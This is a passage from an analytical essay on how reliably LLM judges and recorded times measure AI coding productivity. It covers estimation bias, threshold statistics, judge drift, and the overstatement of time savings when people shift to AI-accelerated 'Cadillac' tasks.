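Recorded time is better evidence than an estimate, but it isn't exact. Developers often fill in ticket logs at the end of the day or week and round the numbers. If someone records half an hour for a ten-minute fix, the entry is three times too high, which on a log scale is as large an error as recording 24 hours for an 8-hour job. People also forget to record short interruptions, time spent thinking about a problem on the way home, or a follow-up fix a week later. Some teams include meetings and review in a ticket's time, which Epoch AI tells its judges to leave out.

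Random errors in the recorded times make a judge look less accurate than it is. If recorded time has a log correlation of 0.8 with the time people actually spent, even a perfect judge can only reach 0.8 against the records. Claude's 0.46 on the software tickets would then correspond to about 0.58 (0.46 / 0.8) against the true times. Random errors also flatten the slope of estimates against recorded time, so part of the apparent range compression could come from poor records.

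Other errors make developers look better at estimating than they are. A developer who estimated four hours may enter four hours as the time spent, or may stretch or cut the work to fit. Either would raise the correlation between developers' estimates and the log, which may explain part of the gap between Claude and the developers in Anthropic's test.

Timing people under supervision avoids many of these problems but creates others. METR timed people on software tasks to measure AI models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes about half the time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that METR averages only the successful attempts for each task. If two people finish in 4 and 6 hours and a third gives up after 10, the recorded average is 5 hours, even though the task takes many people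 longer. Accounting for failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would matter even more, moving the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Some of the recorded times come from people who were allowed to use AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons* notes that METR let people use language models on the research engineering tasks in its collection. A judge that correctly estimated how long those tasks take without AI would then seem to overestimate.

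Records are scarcest for long tasks. The tasks behind METR's original time horizons mostly took people 8 hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says the times for the long tasks are more often guessed than measured. This is a serious gap for anyone counting days with more than 24 estimated hours of work, because those days often depend on very large changes. A judge could estimate accurately on every task with a reliable record and still be far off on the changes that most affect the result.

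### Whose hours count

The correct estimate also depends on who is assumed to do the work. METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same pull requests. The contractors were experienced professionals, so most of the gap probably came from learning an unfamiliar code base and its conventions.

Suppose a maintainer needs one hour for a change, a contractor needs eight, and a judge estimates three. The estimate is three times the maintainer's time and a little over a third of the contractor's. Both recorded times are accurate, so more data or better timekeeping wouldn't settle which one the estimate should match.

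For core contributors to Codex or researchers at an AI company, the time a maintainer would take is a better standard than the time a contractor would take, because these people already know the code and would do the work themselves without AI. A company that calibrated its judge with contractors' times would therefore greatly exaggerate how much time AI saves its staff.

METR's published times for benchmark tasks come from people new to the particular task. They are therefore closer to the contractor's figure and are a poor basis for calibrating a model that estimates the effort in maintainers' work.

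Even among maintainers, the person who wrote a module will change it faster than a colleague from another team. A good validation would therefore record how many changes each engineer had already made to the relevant files, and report the judge's errors separately for newcomers and regulars. If the judge's estimates are accurate for newcomers but three times too high for regulars, a team that knows who usually does the work can still correct them.

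### Designing a better test

A company with old time records could run a much better test than any published so far. It would select changes that its engineers made before they had coding agents, and it would use private repositories so that the judge model hasn't seen the code or related discussion in training. The best records would come from timers that engineers started and stopped as they worked, or from activity logs in their editors. Times entered on tickets would be the next best option, if the company checked some of them against another source.

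The sample should include many long changes, even if they were rare, because they affect the total most. The judge should get the same material and instructions the company plans to use on current work, with dates and remarks about effort removed. The company should finalize the prompt using one set of changes and then test it on another set, ideally from different engineers.

It would then report the log correlation, median ratio, slope and typical error size, along with the results of two simple baselines. One would assign every change the project's median time, and the other would estimate time from the number of lines changed.

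Such a test needn't be enormous. Cognition's figures imply a typical error of a factor of about 2.8. If errors of that size were independent, about 120 changes would be enough to estimate, to within 20%, how far the judge's estimates are too high or too low on average. Changes by the same engineer have related errors, so the company would need more in practice. It would also need roughly that many for each type of work it wanted to examine separately, such as bug fixes or experiments.

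Organisations without old records could use tasks from experiments, such as those that developers did without AI in METR's randomized trial, which recorded how long each one took. Running a model judge on the code from those tasks would be an inexpensive first test of the method Epoch AI used, although the tasks were fairly short.

### A placebo test on older code

Researchers could also check the estimates without recorded working time. They could run the judge on code from before 2021, when engineers had no AI assistants capable of writing much of it, and count how often one person's day exceeds 24 estimated hours. In this placebo test, AI can't have caused any of those days, so each must come from the method or from an unusual event, such as someone merging weeks of work at once.

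A placebo test with the same judges, prompt and rules for assigning hours to days would show how often the combined errors produce extreme days without AI. A judge that estimates 2.5 times too high would turn an ordinary 10-hour day into 25 hours. Even with a perfect judge, a single commit at the end of a long project could push a day over the threshold. Both problems could affect the Codex results.

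If 1% of contributor-days before 2021 were estimated at more than 24 hours of work, these errors alone would probably not explain the 8% that Epoch AI found in the second quarter of 2026. If the earlier figure were 6%, most of the 8% could be an artefact. Epoch AI doesn't report a placebo test of this kind, and Codex is too new to provide one. Researchers would have to use other projects, preferably company-run ones with a stable core team and similar habits for merging code. They should try several, because commit habits differ.

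Adding up the estimated hours over longer periods, such as a month, would help separate the two problems. It would matter much less which day the hours fall on, but a judge that estimates too high would still give totals that are too high. A full-time engineer works about 160 hours a month. If the judge estimates 320 hours for the changes that such an engineer typically merged in a month before 2021, its estimates must be at least double the actual time. The overestimate is probably larger, because engineers also spent time on meetings, reviews and work they never merged.

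The check is much weaker at detecting underestimates. A monthly total of 80 hours might mean that the judge underestimates, or that the engineers spent half their time on other things. A judge that always estimated one hour would also pass the 24-hour test. The placebo test can expose estimates that are too high, but researchers still need recorded times to show that a judge is accurate.

### Code that only exists because of AI

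A judge that passes every test on old code could still give inaccurate estimates for new code. Before coding agents, engineers rarely wrote 3,000 lines of tests for a small feature or rebuilt a tool in another language over a weekend. A judge that is accurate for changes people chose to make by hand has to extrapolate to changes nobody would have made by hand.

Researchers could test this directly by choosing merged, AI-assisted changes at random and paying engineers to redo them without AI. For 50 changes averaging six hours each, that would take 300 hours and cost $45,000 at the $150 an hour METR paid in its first trial. An AI company could easily afford this, but it might struggle to find willing engineers because many now refuse to work without AI.

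The engineers should know the repository but not the particular change, since someone who had already read the solution would finish too quickly. Half of them could reproduce the exact code, and the other half could write any code that behaves the same way. The difference in their times would show how much of the judge's estimate is due to the way AI wrote the code. Some engineers would probably give up on the largest changes. The researchers would have to record those attempts as taking longer than the time the person had worked, such as "more than 20 hours", instead of leaving them out.

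## What estimation errors do to totals and trends

Defenders of judge models often argue that errors on single tasks don't matter much, because random errors should average out over thousands of tasks and a constant bias should cancel when researchers compare one period with another. Anthropic relies on this reasoning when it describes Claude's estimates as useful for "tracking changes over time", even though it found that they covered too narrow a range and were often too high.

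The defence is partly right, but it requires the errors to be independent and the bias to stay constant. It also fails for some statistics, including the share of days above 24 hours.

### The error equation

A simple model separates the kinds of error:

log estimate = a + b × log true hours + error

The logarithms are natural. The constant a is the judge's scale error, and a slope b below 1 represents range compression. The last term is each task's remaining random error, which averages zero on the log scale. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko fit the same equation to agents' forecasts of their own running time.

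Suppose b is 1, there is no random error, and the judge's estimates are always three times the true time. If the typical task grows from 2 to 4 hours, the estimates grow from 6 to 12, so they are too high in both periods but still show the correct doubling. The time savings factor would also be three times too high in both periods but would still show the correct proportional growth.

This works only if a is the same in both periods, and people's estimates suggest that it can vary a lot with the kind of work. *A conversation around the analysis of the SiP effort estimation dataset* (Jones and Cullum, 2019) examines about 10,000 tasks from a company whose 22 developers estimated each task in advance and then logged the hours. The time logged for a given estimate depended on the project, with multipliers from 0.6 to 1.5, so the same estimate could mean 2.5 times as much work on one project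 as on another. If a judge model's errors vary like this, moving engineers between projects could create a trend by itself.

### Why random errors don't simply average out

Random errors that average zero on the log scale don't average zero in hours. Suppose a judge is equally likely to estimate 2.5 times too high or 2.5 times too low. For an 8-hour task, the first error adds 12 hours and the second removes only 4.8.

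If the errors follow a bell curve on the log scale with a standard deviation of 0.9, so that a typical estimate is off by a factor of about 2.5, the mean estimate is too high by a factor of e^(0.9²/2), or about 1.5. Tasks that took 20,000 hours in total would get estimates totalling about 30,000. With more tasks, the ratio of estimated to actual hours would vary less, but it would stay near 1.5.

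Random variation can also make a total too low. The calculation above assumes that estimates scatter around the true time. But a judge with little information may give the typical time for similar-looking changes, in which case the true times scatter around the estimate. In the data that Jones and Cullum analysed, tasks estimated at 100 hours took a geometric mean of 38 hours, which is close to the typical time, and an ordinary mean of 63 hours. A judge that estimated 38 hours for each of these tasks would be about right for a typical task, but its total would be 40% too low.

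Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022), in *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, point out that only estimates of the average outcome can safely be added up. Adding up most likely times, for example, doesn't give the most likely total. They found that experienced professionals made this mistake when they combined estimates for separate tasks. Epoch AI asks its judges for a single number of hours without specifying whether it means the average, the median or the most likely time, so it is unclear whether the estimates can safely be added up.

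Either distortion cancels in a ratio over time if the amount of random error stays the same, but that amount might change. If a better judge reduced the standard deviation from 0.9 to 0.5, with a and b unchanged, the estimated total would fall by about 24% for the same work.

Averaging also fails to remove errors that tasks share. If a judge's estimates assume the wrong level of familiarity with a repository, they will be wrong in a similar way for every change there. Suppose the log errors have a standard deviation of 0.9. If they are independent, their average over 10,000 tasks would typically amount to an error of under 1%. If the errors of any two tasks have a correlation of 0.1, the average would typically be off by a factor of about 1.33, and another million tasks would hardly reduce that.

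Model judges also share errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, while independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong. With the same correlation, a panel of three like Epoch AI's would be worth about 1.7 independent judges.

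*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family or the prompt style didn't eliminate the shared errors. Both studies used tasks with right or wrong answers, so the exact figures may not apply to estimates in hours.

### Growth that looks too small

Compression makes growth look smaller than it is. If b is 0.7 and every task becomes four times as large, the estimates rise by a factor of only 4^0.7, or about 2.6. A constant correction can't fix this, because dividing both periods' estimates by the same number leaves the ratio at 2.6.

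A team that knew b could reverse the calculation, but b is hard to measure. Jørgensen and Kitchenham show why in *Interpretation problems related to the use of regression models*, using data on the size and effort of software projects. Suppose log size and log effort have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8. The regression slope is then 0.8 whichever one is predicted from the other. Predicting effort from size suggests that effort grows more slowly than size, while predicting size from effort suggests that effort grows faster. In one real dataset, the two analyses gave opposite conclusions, both statistically significant.

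Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Kitchenham (2012), in *How Does Project Size Affect Cost Estimation Error?*, find the same problem in research on cost overruns. Studies that measure a project's size by its actual cost report that overruns increase with size, while studies that use estimated cost report that overruns decrease or stay the same. This difference is partly a statistical artefact. Sorting by actual cost puts projects that happened to go badly in the "large" group, and sorting by estimated cost puts projects with unusually high estimates there.

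A plot of a judge's errors against recorded time can therefore show compression partly because the records contain errors. Suppose the measured slope is 0.7, but random recording errors make up a fifth of the variance in logged time on the log scale. The corrected slope is 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. An estimated 2.6-fold rise would then correspond to a true rise of about threefold, rather than the fourfold rise implied by the measured slope. Jørgensen and colleagues consider controlled experiments more reliable than such plots. Those experiments also suggest that people underestimate larger tasks more, but all the tasks tested were small.

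Compression also makes the total depend on how engineers divide their work into changes. With b at 0.7 and no other errors, a judge estimates 4.3 hours for an 8-hour change. If the engineer splits the same work into four 2-hour changes, the judge estimates 1.6 hours for each, which raises the total by about half, to 6.5 hours.

### What a threshold does to errors

A constant bias in the estimates doesn't cancel when researchers count the days above a fixed number of hours, because it changes which days they count.

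Suppose the true amount of work per contributor-day has a median of 5 hours and a log standard deviation of 0.6. About 0.4% of days then exceed 24 hours. Suppose also that the judge's errors in the daily totals are random, with the same standard deviation of 0.6. (This is less than the 0.9 for single tasks because errors partly average out on days with several changes.) The combined standard deviation is √(0.6² + 0.6²), or about 0.85. The share of days above 24 hours rises to about 3%, and most of those days exceed it only because of the judge's errors.

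The next table shows what happens if the true median then rises by half, from 5 to 7.5 hours.

| Judge | Share above 24 hours before | Share after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.4% | 2.6% | 5.9-fold |
| Random errors | 3.2% | 8.5% | 2.6-fold |
| Random errors, and 1.5 times too high | 8.5% | 18.6% | 2.2-fold |

The true growth is 1.5-fold in every row. The share grows faster than the work because a small shift of the whole distribution moves many days across a threshold far out in its tail. Random errors raise the share but make its growth look smaller. If the work stayed the same and the judge's estimates drifted up by half, the share would also rise from 3.2% to 8.5%, so a reader couldn't tell drift from real growth using the shares alone.

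In the Codex figures, for example, the share of contributor-days above 24 estimated hours rose about sevenfold between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The share above 12 hours rose only threefold, from 7.2% to 21.4%, and neither increase measures the growth in output.

If the daily estimates roughly follow a bell curve on the log scale, the two shares determine the whole distribution. The median day then rises from about 3.9 to 5.6 estimated hours (1.4-fold), the mean rises about 1.7-fold, and the log standard deviation grows from about 0.77 to 0.97. This calculation is rough because only nine days in late 2025 exceeded 24 hours and the real distribution may have a different shape. It still suggests a much smaller change than "sevenfold" does, although a 1.7-fold rise within months would be large if it were real.

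The wider spread could mean that some contributors began running many agents while others carried on as before. It could also mean that the judges make larger errors on the kinds of changes agents produce.

Epoch AI's intervals also don't account for the dependence between one person's days. Someone who runs ten agents on Monday will probably do so on Tuesday. For a similar reason, METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) warns against treating transcripts from the same person as independent.

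The standard correction divides the number of observations by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of days per person and ρ is the correlation between days from the same person. With 41 people, about 21 days each and a correlation of 0.1, the 844 contributor-days in the second quarter of 2026 count as only about 285 independent observations. The 90% interval for the 8.2% share would widen from 6.8–9.9% to about 5.9–11.3%. The real correlation is unknown, but Epoch AI could avoid assuming one by resampling whole people instead of days. That would also show how much the result depends on a few prolific contributors.

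### When the bias changes

A judge's estimates for the same amount of work can rise or fall over time even if the model and prompt stay the same, because the material it is given changes. For example, AI-written descriptions and code comments may keep getting longer and more detailed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that this could matter. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025), a Gemini model rated correct and incorrect code more favourably when the variable names were longer, although the code did the same thing. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, giving GPT-5.6 Sol more information about a task systematically lengthened its forecasts of its own running time. Neither study tested estimates of human hours, so they show only that irrelevant or additional detail can shift a model's judgement.

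Better descriptions could also reduce the judge's random errors, which would itself affect totals and the share of extreme days. Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, found that descriptions of agent-written pull requests matched the code slightly better than descriptions of human-written ones, so estimates for agent-written work might be more accurate.

The way work is divided into pull requests may be changing too. Ogenrwot and Businge compared 24,014 merged pull requests by agents with 5,081 by people. The two groups differed most in the number of commits, less in files touched, and least in lines added. Agents' changes tended to be smaller and more localised. If people increasingly merge several small changes where they once merged a large one, a judge that compresses its estimates will produce a higher total of hours for the same work.

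Epoch AI uses commit dates to spread each pull request's hours over days. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that pull requests written by Codex contained significantly fewer commits than similar human ones, while those written by Devin contained more. With fewer commits, the same hours could fall on fewer days, and more days could total over 24 hours. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on which agent a team uses.

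Replacing the judge can cause a much more abrupt change. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had agents forecast their own running time, Sol's forecasts averaged about three times the actual time and GPT-6 Astra's about 1.4 times. Switching from Sol to Astra would therefore cut the forecasts for the same tasks by roughly half. Epoch AI's three judges also give estimates at different levels, but it used all three for every period, so its published trend doesn't have this problem. The risk is greater for long-running series such as the one Anthropic plans, because switching to a newer model may break the comparison with earlier results even if the new model's estimates are more accurate.

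Drift would have to be large to explain the whole rise in the Codex figures. If the spread of the estimates had stayed at its late-2025 level, they would have had to drift up by a factor of about 1.7 to match the new share above 12 hours, and about 1.9 to match the new share above 24. Even the earlier example of wordier code, with an exponent of 0.5, raises estimates by a factor of only 1.35, and that example compares work with and without AI, whereas Codex contributors probably used AI in both periods. Drift could more easily explain part of the rise, especially together with changes in how contributors commit and package their work.

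### Making periods comparable

The easiest precaution is to keep the judge's model version, prompt and settings the same. AI companies eventually withdraw old models, so a team that wants a long series of estimates could also use an open-weight model as a judge and keep its own copy.

When a team changes the judge, it should rescore all the old work with the new one. Multiplying the old estimates by a single conversion factor isn't enough if the two judges have different slopes. For example, Sol's slope for its own running times is 0.89, and Astra's is 1.12. With slopes that different, a conversion factor that was right for short tasks would be off by almost three times for tasks 100 times as long.

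Rescoring doesn't help if the descriptions have changed. A team could have one model rewrite every description in the same plain style, remove code comments, and check whether the trend remains. It could also track the features that *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) measures in pull request descriptions, including length and the use of headers, lists and emoji. If these jumped at the same time as estimated hours, that would be a warning sign.

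The team should also shuffle old and new changes together and remove their dates, so the judge can't adjust its estimates to when a change was made. Library versions and the names of AI models in the code can still reveal roughly when someone wrote it. Asking the judge to guess the year would show how well the precautions worked.

The best protection against estimation errors is to calibrate the judge on tasks from each period for which unassisted time was recorded. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends using a calibration set to correct a judge's results and reporting confidence intervals for the corrected figures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that reusing a calibration in a new context is justified only if the judge's calibration is effectively the same there. A correction fitted to code from 2020 could therefore be wrong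 for code from 2026.

Calibrating a trend takes more data than calibrating a single period, because a trend compares two periods and the calibration of each is uncertain. If 120 independent tasks are enough to estimate the level in one period to within about 20%, the ratio between two such periods is uncertain by about 30%. Getting the ratio to within 20% would take roughly 240 tasks per period. For recent work, that would probably mean paying engineers to redo all 240 without AI.

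Teams should publish the full distribution of estimated hours per day, along with the mean, the median and anonymous results for each contributor. Readers who think the judge's estimates are double the true figures could then look at the share of days above 48 estimated hours instead of 24. They could also check whether estimated hours per day had grown across the whole team or only for a few people.

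## When AI changes which work gets done

Even if a judge model always estimated correctly how long a person would have needed without AI, dividing those hours by the hours people spent could overstate how much AI had helped them. AI speeds up some tasks far more than others, and people respond by doing more of the tasks it speeds up most. The judge then estimates how long this new mix of work would have taken without AI, although nobody would have chosen that mix if they had to work unassisted. Economists have studied the same problem in price statistics for a century.

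### A worked week

For example, an engineer might work 40 hours a week on two kinds of task. Core tasks, such as changes to a training program, take 3 hours each by hand, and small internal tools take 2 hours each. Without AI, the engineer finishes 10 core tasks and 5 tools a week. With AI, a core task takes 2 hours and a tool takes 0.2 hours. If the engineer still spends 30 hours on core tasks and 10 on tools, they now finish 15 core tasks and 50 tools a week.

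A perfect judge would estimate 15 × 3 + 50 × 2 = 145 unassisted hours for that week, so the time savings factor is 145 / 40, or about 3.6. Spread evenly over five days, that is 29 hours a day, so every day would pass the 24-hour threshold in the Codex analysis.

The speedup is much smaller for the old week's work. With AI, its 10 core tasks and 5 tools would take 10 × 2 + 5 × 0.2 = 21 hours instead of 40, so AI makes the old mix only 40 / 21, or about 1.9, times faster.

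Both calculations are correct, but neither gives the uplift, which depends on what the additional tasks are worth. Under Cobb-Douglas, a common assumption in economics, the value of a week's work would be core^0.75 × tools^0.25. An engineer maximizing this value always spends 75% of the time on core tasks and 25% on tools, however long each task takes. The number of core tasks has risen 1.5-fold and the number of tools tenfold, so the value has risen by a factor of 1.5^0.75 × 10^0.25, or about 2.4. The time savings factor is 50% higher than this true gain.

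The size of this overstatement changes over time, so it doesn't cancel when researchers compare two periods. Suppose the next model cuts the time needed to make a tool to 0.05 hours but leaves core tasks at 2 hours. The engineer now makes 200 tools a week, and the estimated total rises to 445 hours. The time savings factor roughly triples, from 3.6 to 11.1, while the true gain rises only from 2.4 to 3.4.

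### Why the true gain usually lies between the two factors

In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) calls the two factors uplift on old tasks and uplift on new tasks and shows that the uplift in value should normally lie between them. This holds if the engineer chose the better of the available weeks, both before and after AI, and if doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much.

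With AI, the engineer could have done 1.9 times the old mix in 40 hours, or about 19 core tasks and 9.5 tools. They chose 15 core tasks and 50 tools instead, so the new week must be worth at least 1.9 times the old week. Before AI, the engineer could have done a small version of the new mix, with about 4.1 core tasks and 13.8 tools. They chose 10 core tasks and 5 tools instead, so the old week was worth at least as much as the small version. The new week is 3.6 times the small version, so it is worth at most 3.6 times the old week.

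Statisticians use the same reasoning for the cost of living, with prices in place of hours. An index that keeps the old shopping basket (a Laspeyres index) exaggerates how much a price rise hurts people, because they can switch to things that have become relatively cheap. An index based on the new basket (a Paasche index) understates it. The economist Konüs proved in 1924 that the true change lies between the two.

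The bounds are far apart when AI speeds up some tasks much more than others. In one of METR's examples, an engineer divides the day equally between documents and pull requests, and AI doubles the speed of pull requests only. The gain is 33% on the old tasks and 50% on the new ones. In a second example, AI makes pull requests five times as fast, and the gains are 67% and 200%. Very uneven savings seem to be normal. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports that the task with the largest saving accounted for about 70% of a user's total time saved.

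The gap also depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The next table uses the same speedups as the worked week but varies the elasticity.

| Elasticity of substitution | Core tasks | Tools | True gain | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 19.0 | 9.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 17.7 | 22.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
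| 1 (the worked week) | 15.0 | 50.0 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 2 | 6.2 | 137.9 | 3.6 | 7.4 |

The old mix of tasks would be 1.9 times faster in every row. The time savings factor is correct in the first row and twice as high as it should be in the last. Researchers couldn't tell these cases apart from the total hours alone, but they could if they also knew how the mix had changed.

### When the bounds fail

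Epoch AI treats its estimated hours as an upper bound on time saved, citing METR's argument. This holds only under certain conditions, some of which are doubtful for software engineers.

The first is that the judge estimates hours accurately. If it estimated half the true hours, the factor of 3.6 would become 1.8, which is below the true gain of 2.4.

The bounds also hold only if people know where AI helps them. Suppose an engineer spends 20 hours a week on documents and 20 on code. AI makes the documents three times faster and doesn't affect the code, but the engineer believes the opposite and moves to 35 hours of code and 5 of documents. The old mix would be 1.5 times faster with AI. The new mix would have taken 35 + 15 = 50 hours without it, so its time savings factor is only 1.25. If the two kinds of work have equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas formula, the true gain is about 1.15, below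 both supposed bounds. METR acknowledges that mistaken beliefs can reverse the order of the bounds. Learning can too, since people may spend time on AI now expecting it to help them later.

The calculation must cover all the person's work. If researchers can see only the tools from the example week, they will get a factor of 10, which isn't the factor for the new mix of work as a whole.

Finally, value must grow in proportion to the work, so that doubling every kind of task doubles the value of the week. Cunningham and Whitfill show that without this assumption, researchers can still define the gain as the ratio of the time needed to reach a given level of value without AI to the time needed with it, but the ratio then depends on the level they choose. The old-task factor is a lower bound on this ratio at the old level of value, and the new-task factor is an upper bound at the new level.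 If a person's output has strongly diminishing returns, the actual value can rise by less than either ratio.

### Cadillac tasks

Tom Cunningham of METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick, and that is worth far less than the time it would take by hand. Suppose an engineer would spend at most one hour on a dashboard that would take 40 hours to build by hand. The engineer wouldn't build it without AI, but AI reduces the work to half an hour, so the engineer builds it and gains half an hour's worth of value. A judge would correctly estimate 40 unassisted hours, which implies a saving of 39.5 hours, or 79 times the real gain.

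This error has no upper limit. If the dashboard would have taken 400 hours by hand, the engineer would gain the same amount as before, but the apparent saving would be ten times larger. Cunningham and Whitfill picture this as an L-shaped demand curve, where people do almost none of the task until the time it takes falls close to zero, and then do a great deal of it.

They give the example of one of their own number, who started building apps for himself with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working app in one attempt. Apps that would once have taken months now took minutes, but they consider it a mistake to conclude that his productivity had massively increased. He had built almost no personal software before, which suggests that it was never worth much to him relative to the time it took.

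They also suggest that Cadillac tasks help explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times as productive with AI while economic growth remains modest. This can only be part of the explanation, because many workers hardly use AI and people misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

Kwa gives examples from METR's own work. Staff have generated a diagram of the dependencies between all the tasks in a project, a web interface for following long agent runs, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics just to check one result. Each of these has some value, and the reworked statistics could have caught an important mistake, but nobody would have spent several days on them without a specific reason for doubt.

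### How much of the work is additional

The best-known figure comes from *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), which surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. On average, they estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Their examples included interactive dashboards, documentation and tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. The company also classified tasks in its Claude Code data and found that 8.6% were fixes for "papercuts", minor annoyances that engineers would normally leave alone.

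The 27% figure is imprecise because Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* let people choose only from five bands, each 20 percentage points wide. If the company averaged the midpoints, the answers are consistent with an average anywhere from 17% to 37%. The figure is also more than a year old, and AI has since made much larger pieces of optional work take little effort.

One METR staff member reviewed eight pieces of their AI-assisted work from pull requests and issues, and judged that they wouldn't have done 3.5 of the eight without AI. Those 3.5 made up about 47% of the time the eight were estimated to take without AI. With such a small sample, even a simple interval for the share of 3.5 in 8 runs from about 17% to 74%, and all eight pieces came from the same person.

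Additional work isn't necessarily low-value work, so subtracting these percentages from the estimated hours isn't justified. If AI makes someone faster and they work the same hours, most of what they produce may be additional. With a time savings factor of 3, a 40-hour week contains 120 estimated hours. The person could have done at most 40 of them without AI, so at least two-thirds of the work would not have happened that week. In the first row of the table above, nearly half of the estimated hours are additional, yet the factor of 1.9 is exactly right because the mix of tasks hasn't changed.

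Anthropic's narrower question covered only work that no one would have done otherwise. It left out work that someone would have done later or that another employee would have picked up. The 27% is therefore closer to a measure of Cadillac tasks than a count of all additional work would be. But it probably includes some valuable projects that the company had no staff for, and it misses low-value work that someone would eventually have done.

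Another way to look for substitution is to ask people separately about speed and value. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found a median speed gain of 3x and median value gains of 1.4x to 2x, depending on the question. Substitution would produce this pattern, and METR had predicted it. METR found the answers broadly consistent, although two value questions that should have given roughly equivalent results didn't. The evidence is weak because people may misjudge both their speed and the value of their work.

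### Does people's choice of extra work show that it is valuable?

One reply to the Cadillac argument is that engineers are busy and wouldn't bother with extra work that had no value. This is a good reason not to value the work at zero. Someone who builds a tool with AI in 12 minutes presumably considers it worth at least 12 minutes. If they wouldn't have spent two hours building it by hand, it was probably worth less than two hours to them. Its value is therefore somewhere between 12 minutes and two hours, but a judge always counts it as the full two hours.

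The range is too wide to be much help for heavily accelerated work. Kwa estimates that most people get a speedup of less than 25x on barely useful code, so each estimated hour of it must be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of the ordinary code they would write by hand. At that rate, 100 estimated hours of such code are worth at least four hours. The reply shows that the code has some value, but the estimate could still be 25 times too high.

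Earlier AI models can narrow the range. If last year's model could have built the same tool in half an hour and the engineer still didn't ask for it, the tool was probably worth less than half an hour of the engineer's time, which lowers the upper limit from two hours. Likewise, in Cunningham and Whitfill's example, earlier coding tools had already made personal apps much quicker to build, but the person still hadn't built any. A company could look up when its engineers started doing each kind of task and how long the task took with the AI available then. This wouldn't work for tasks that are valuable only because of something new, such as building a tool to analyse the latest model.

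The reply also depends on engineers choosing work in the company's interest and judging its benefits correctly. In METR's first trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had slowed them down. Kwa adds that writing code with AI can be fun, which may lead people to do more of it than their research needs. For example, an engineer might enjoy building a dashboard that doesn't help improve the company's models.

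Effort estimates can also understate the value of work. An engineer might spend 12 minutes on a tool for personal use that saves ten colleagues an hour each. One Anthropic researcher described running many copies of Claude to try different approaches to the same problem, which may produce mostly discarded code and one very good idea. Neither the engineer's time nor a judge's estimate would capture that value. Data on whether people use the tools, and whether the experiments change any decisions, would be more convincing evidence of value than the fact that somebody chose to do the work.

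### Changes in which tasks, code and people are in the data

Several other problems can resemble task substitution, but they have different causes and need different corrections.

#### Tasks done without AI

Transcripts contain only the work that people gave to AI. Staff told Anthropic that they preferred to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and one said they probably wouldn't bother with Claude for anything they expected to take less than ten minutes. Time savings are therefore likely to be higher on delegated tasks than on the rest of the job, even if AI has no effect on which tasks people do.

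Merged pull requests include code written by hand, so the Codex figures avoid some of this bias. But the figures leave out days without commits. Suppose an engineer's weekly output stays at 50 estimated hours, but coding now takes two days instead of five, leaving three for planning and review. The average per contributor-day rises from 10 to 25 estimated hours. Reporting estimated hours per person per week would avoid this problem.

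Task selection also affects experiments. METR points out that developers in its trials didn't know whether they would be allowed to use AI, so they may have chosen tasks as if each would take somewhere between its time with AI and its time without. The trials may therefore measure something between the old-task and new-task factors. When developers withheld the tasks they least wanted to do by hand, the results moved further from the new-task factor.

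#### Code that exists only to run agents

Engineers now write instruction files for AI agents, build programs to coordinate several agents, and test the agents. This work is part of using AI, so the time people spend on it should count in the hours worked, but its output should not count in the estimated unassisted hours. Suppose an engineer works 10 hours, 2 of them on agent set-up, and the judge estimates that the useful work would take 30 hours unassisted and the set-up 6. The correct speedup factor is 30 / 10 = 3. Counting the set-up as output raises it to 36 / 10 = 3.6, and leaving the set-up out of both figures raises it to 30 / 8 = 3.75.

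Epoch AI's prompt doesn't include METR's rule that agent set-up counts for zero hours. Such a rule would be hard to write for Codex because Codex is itself a coding agent, and a filter that removed code for running agents could also remove much of the team's work on the product. A judge would have to distinguish features for customers from files that help the team's own agents work on the repository.

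#### Newcomers who start committing

AI lets new people contribute code, including some who previously couldn't and some who worked only on another part of the system. If 40 engineers average 10 estimated hours a day and 20 newcomers start averaging 2, the overall average falls to 7.3 although nobody has slowed down. The average can also rise without anyone speeding up, if occasional contributors leave. Kwa raises this possibility about Anthropic's figure for code per contributor, because the company counts anyone who has authored code in the past twelve months, but he thinks it unlikely that the number of contributors has shrunk much.

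Epoch AI's restriction to 41 collaborators reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the group's most active members can change from quarter to quarter. Following only the people who contributed in both periods would be a useful check, but it would leave out any benefit from the newcomers, which may be large. A backend engineer told Anthropic that they had used Claude to build a complex user interface they couldn't have built alone. If a specialist would otherwise have built it in ten hours, then ten hours is the right estimate. If nobody would have built it, the question is again what the interface was worth.

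#### Repairs to earlier AI output

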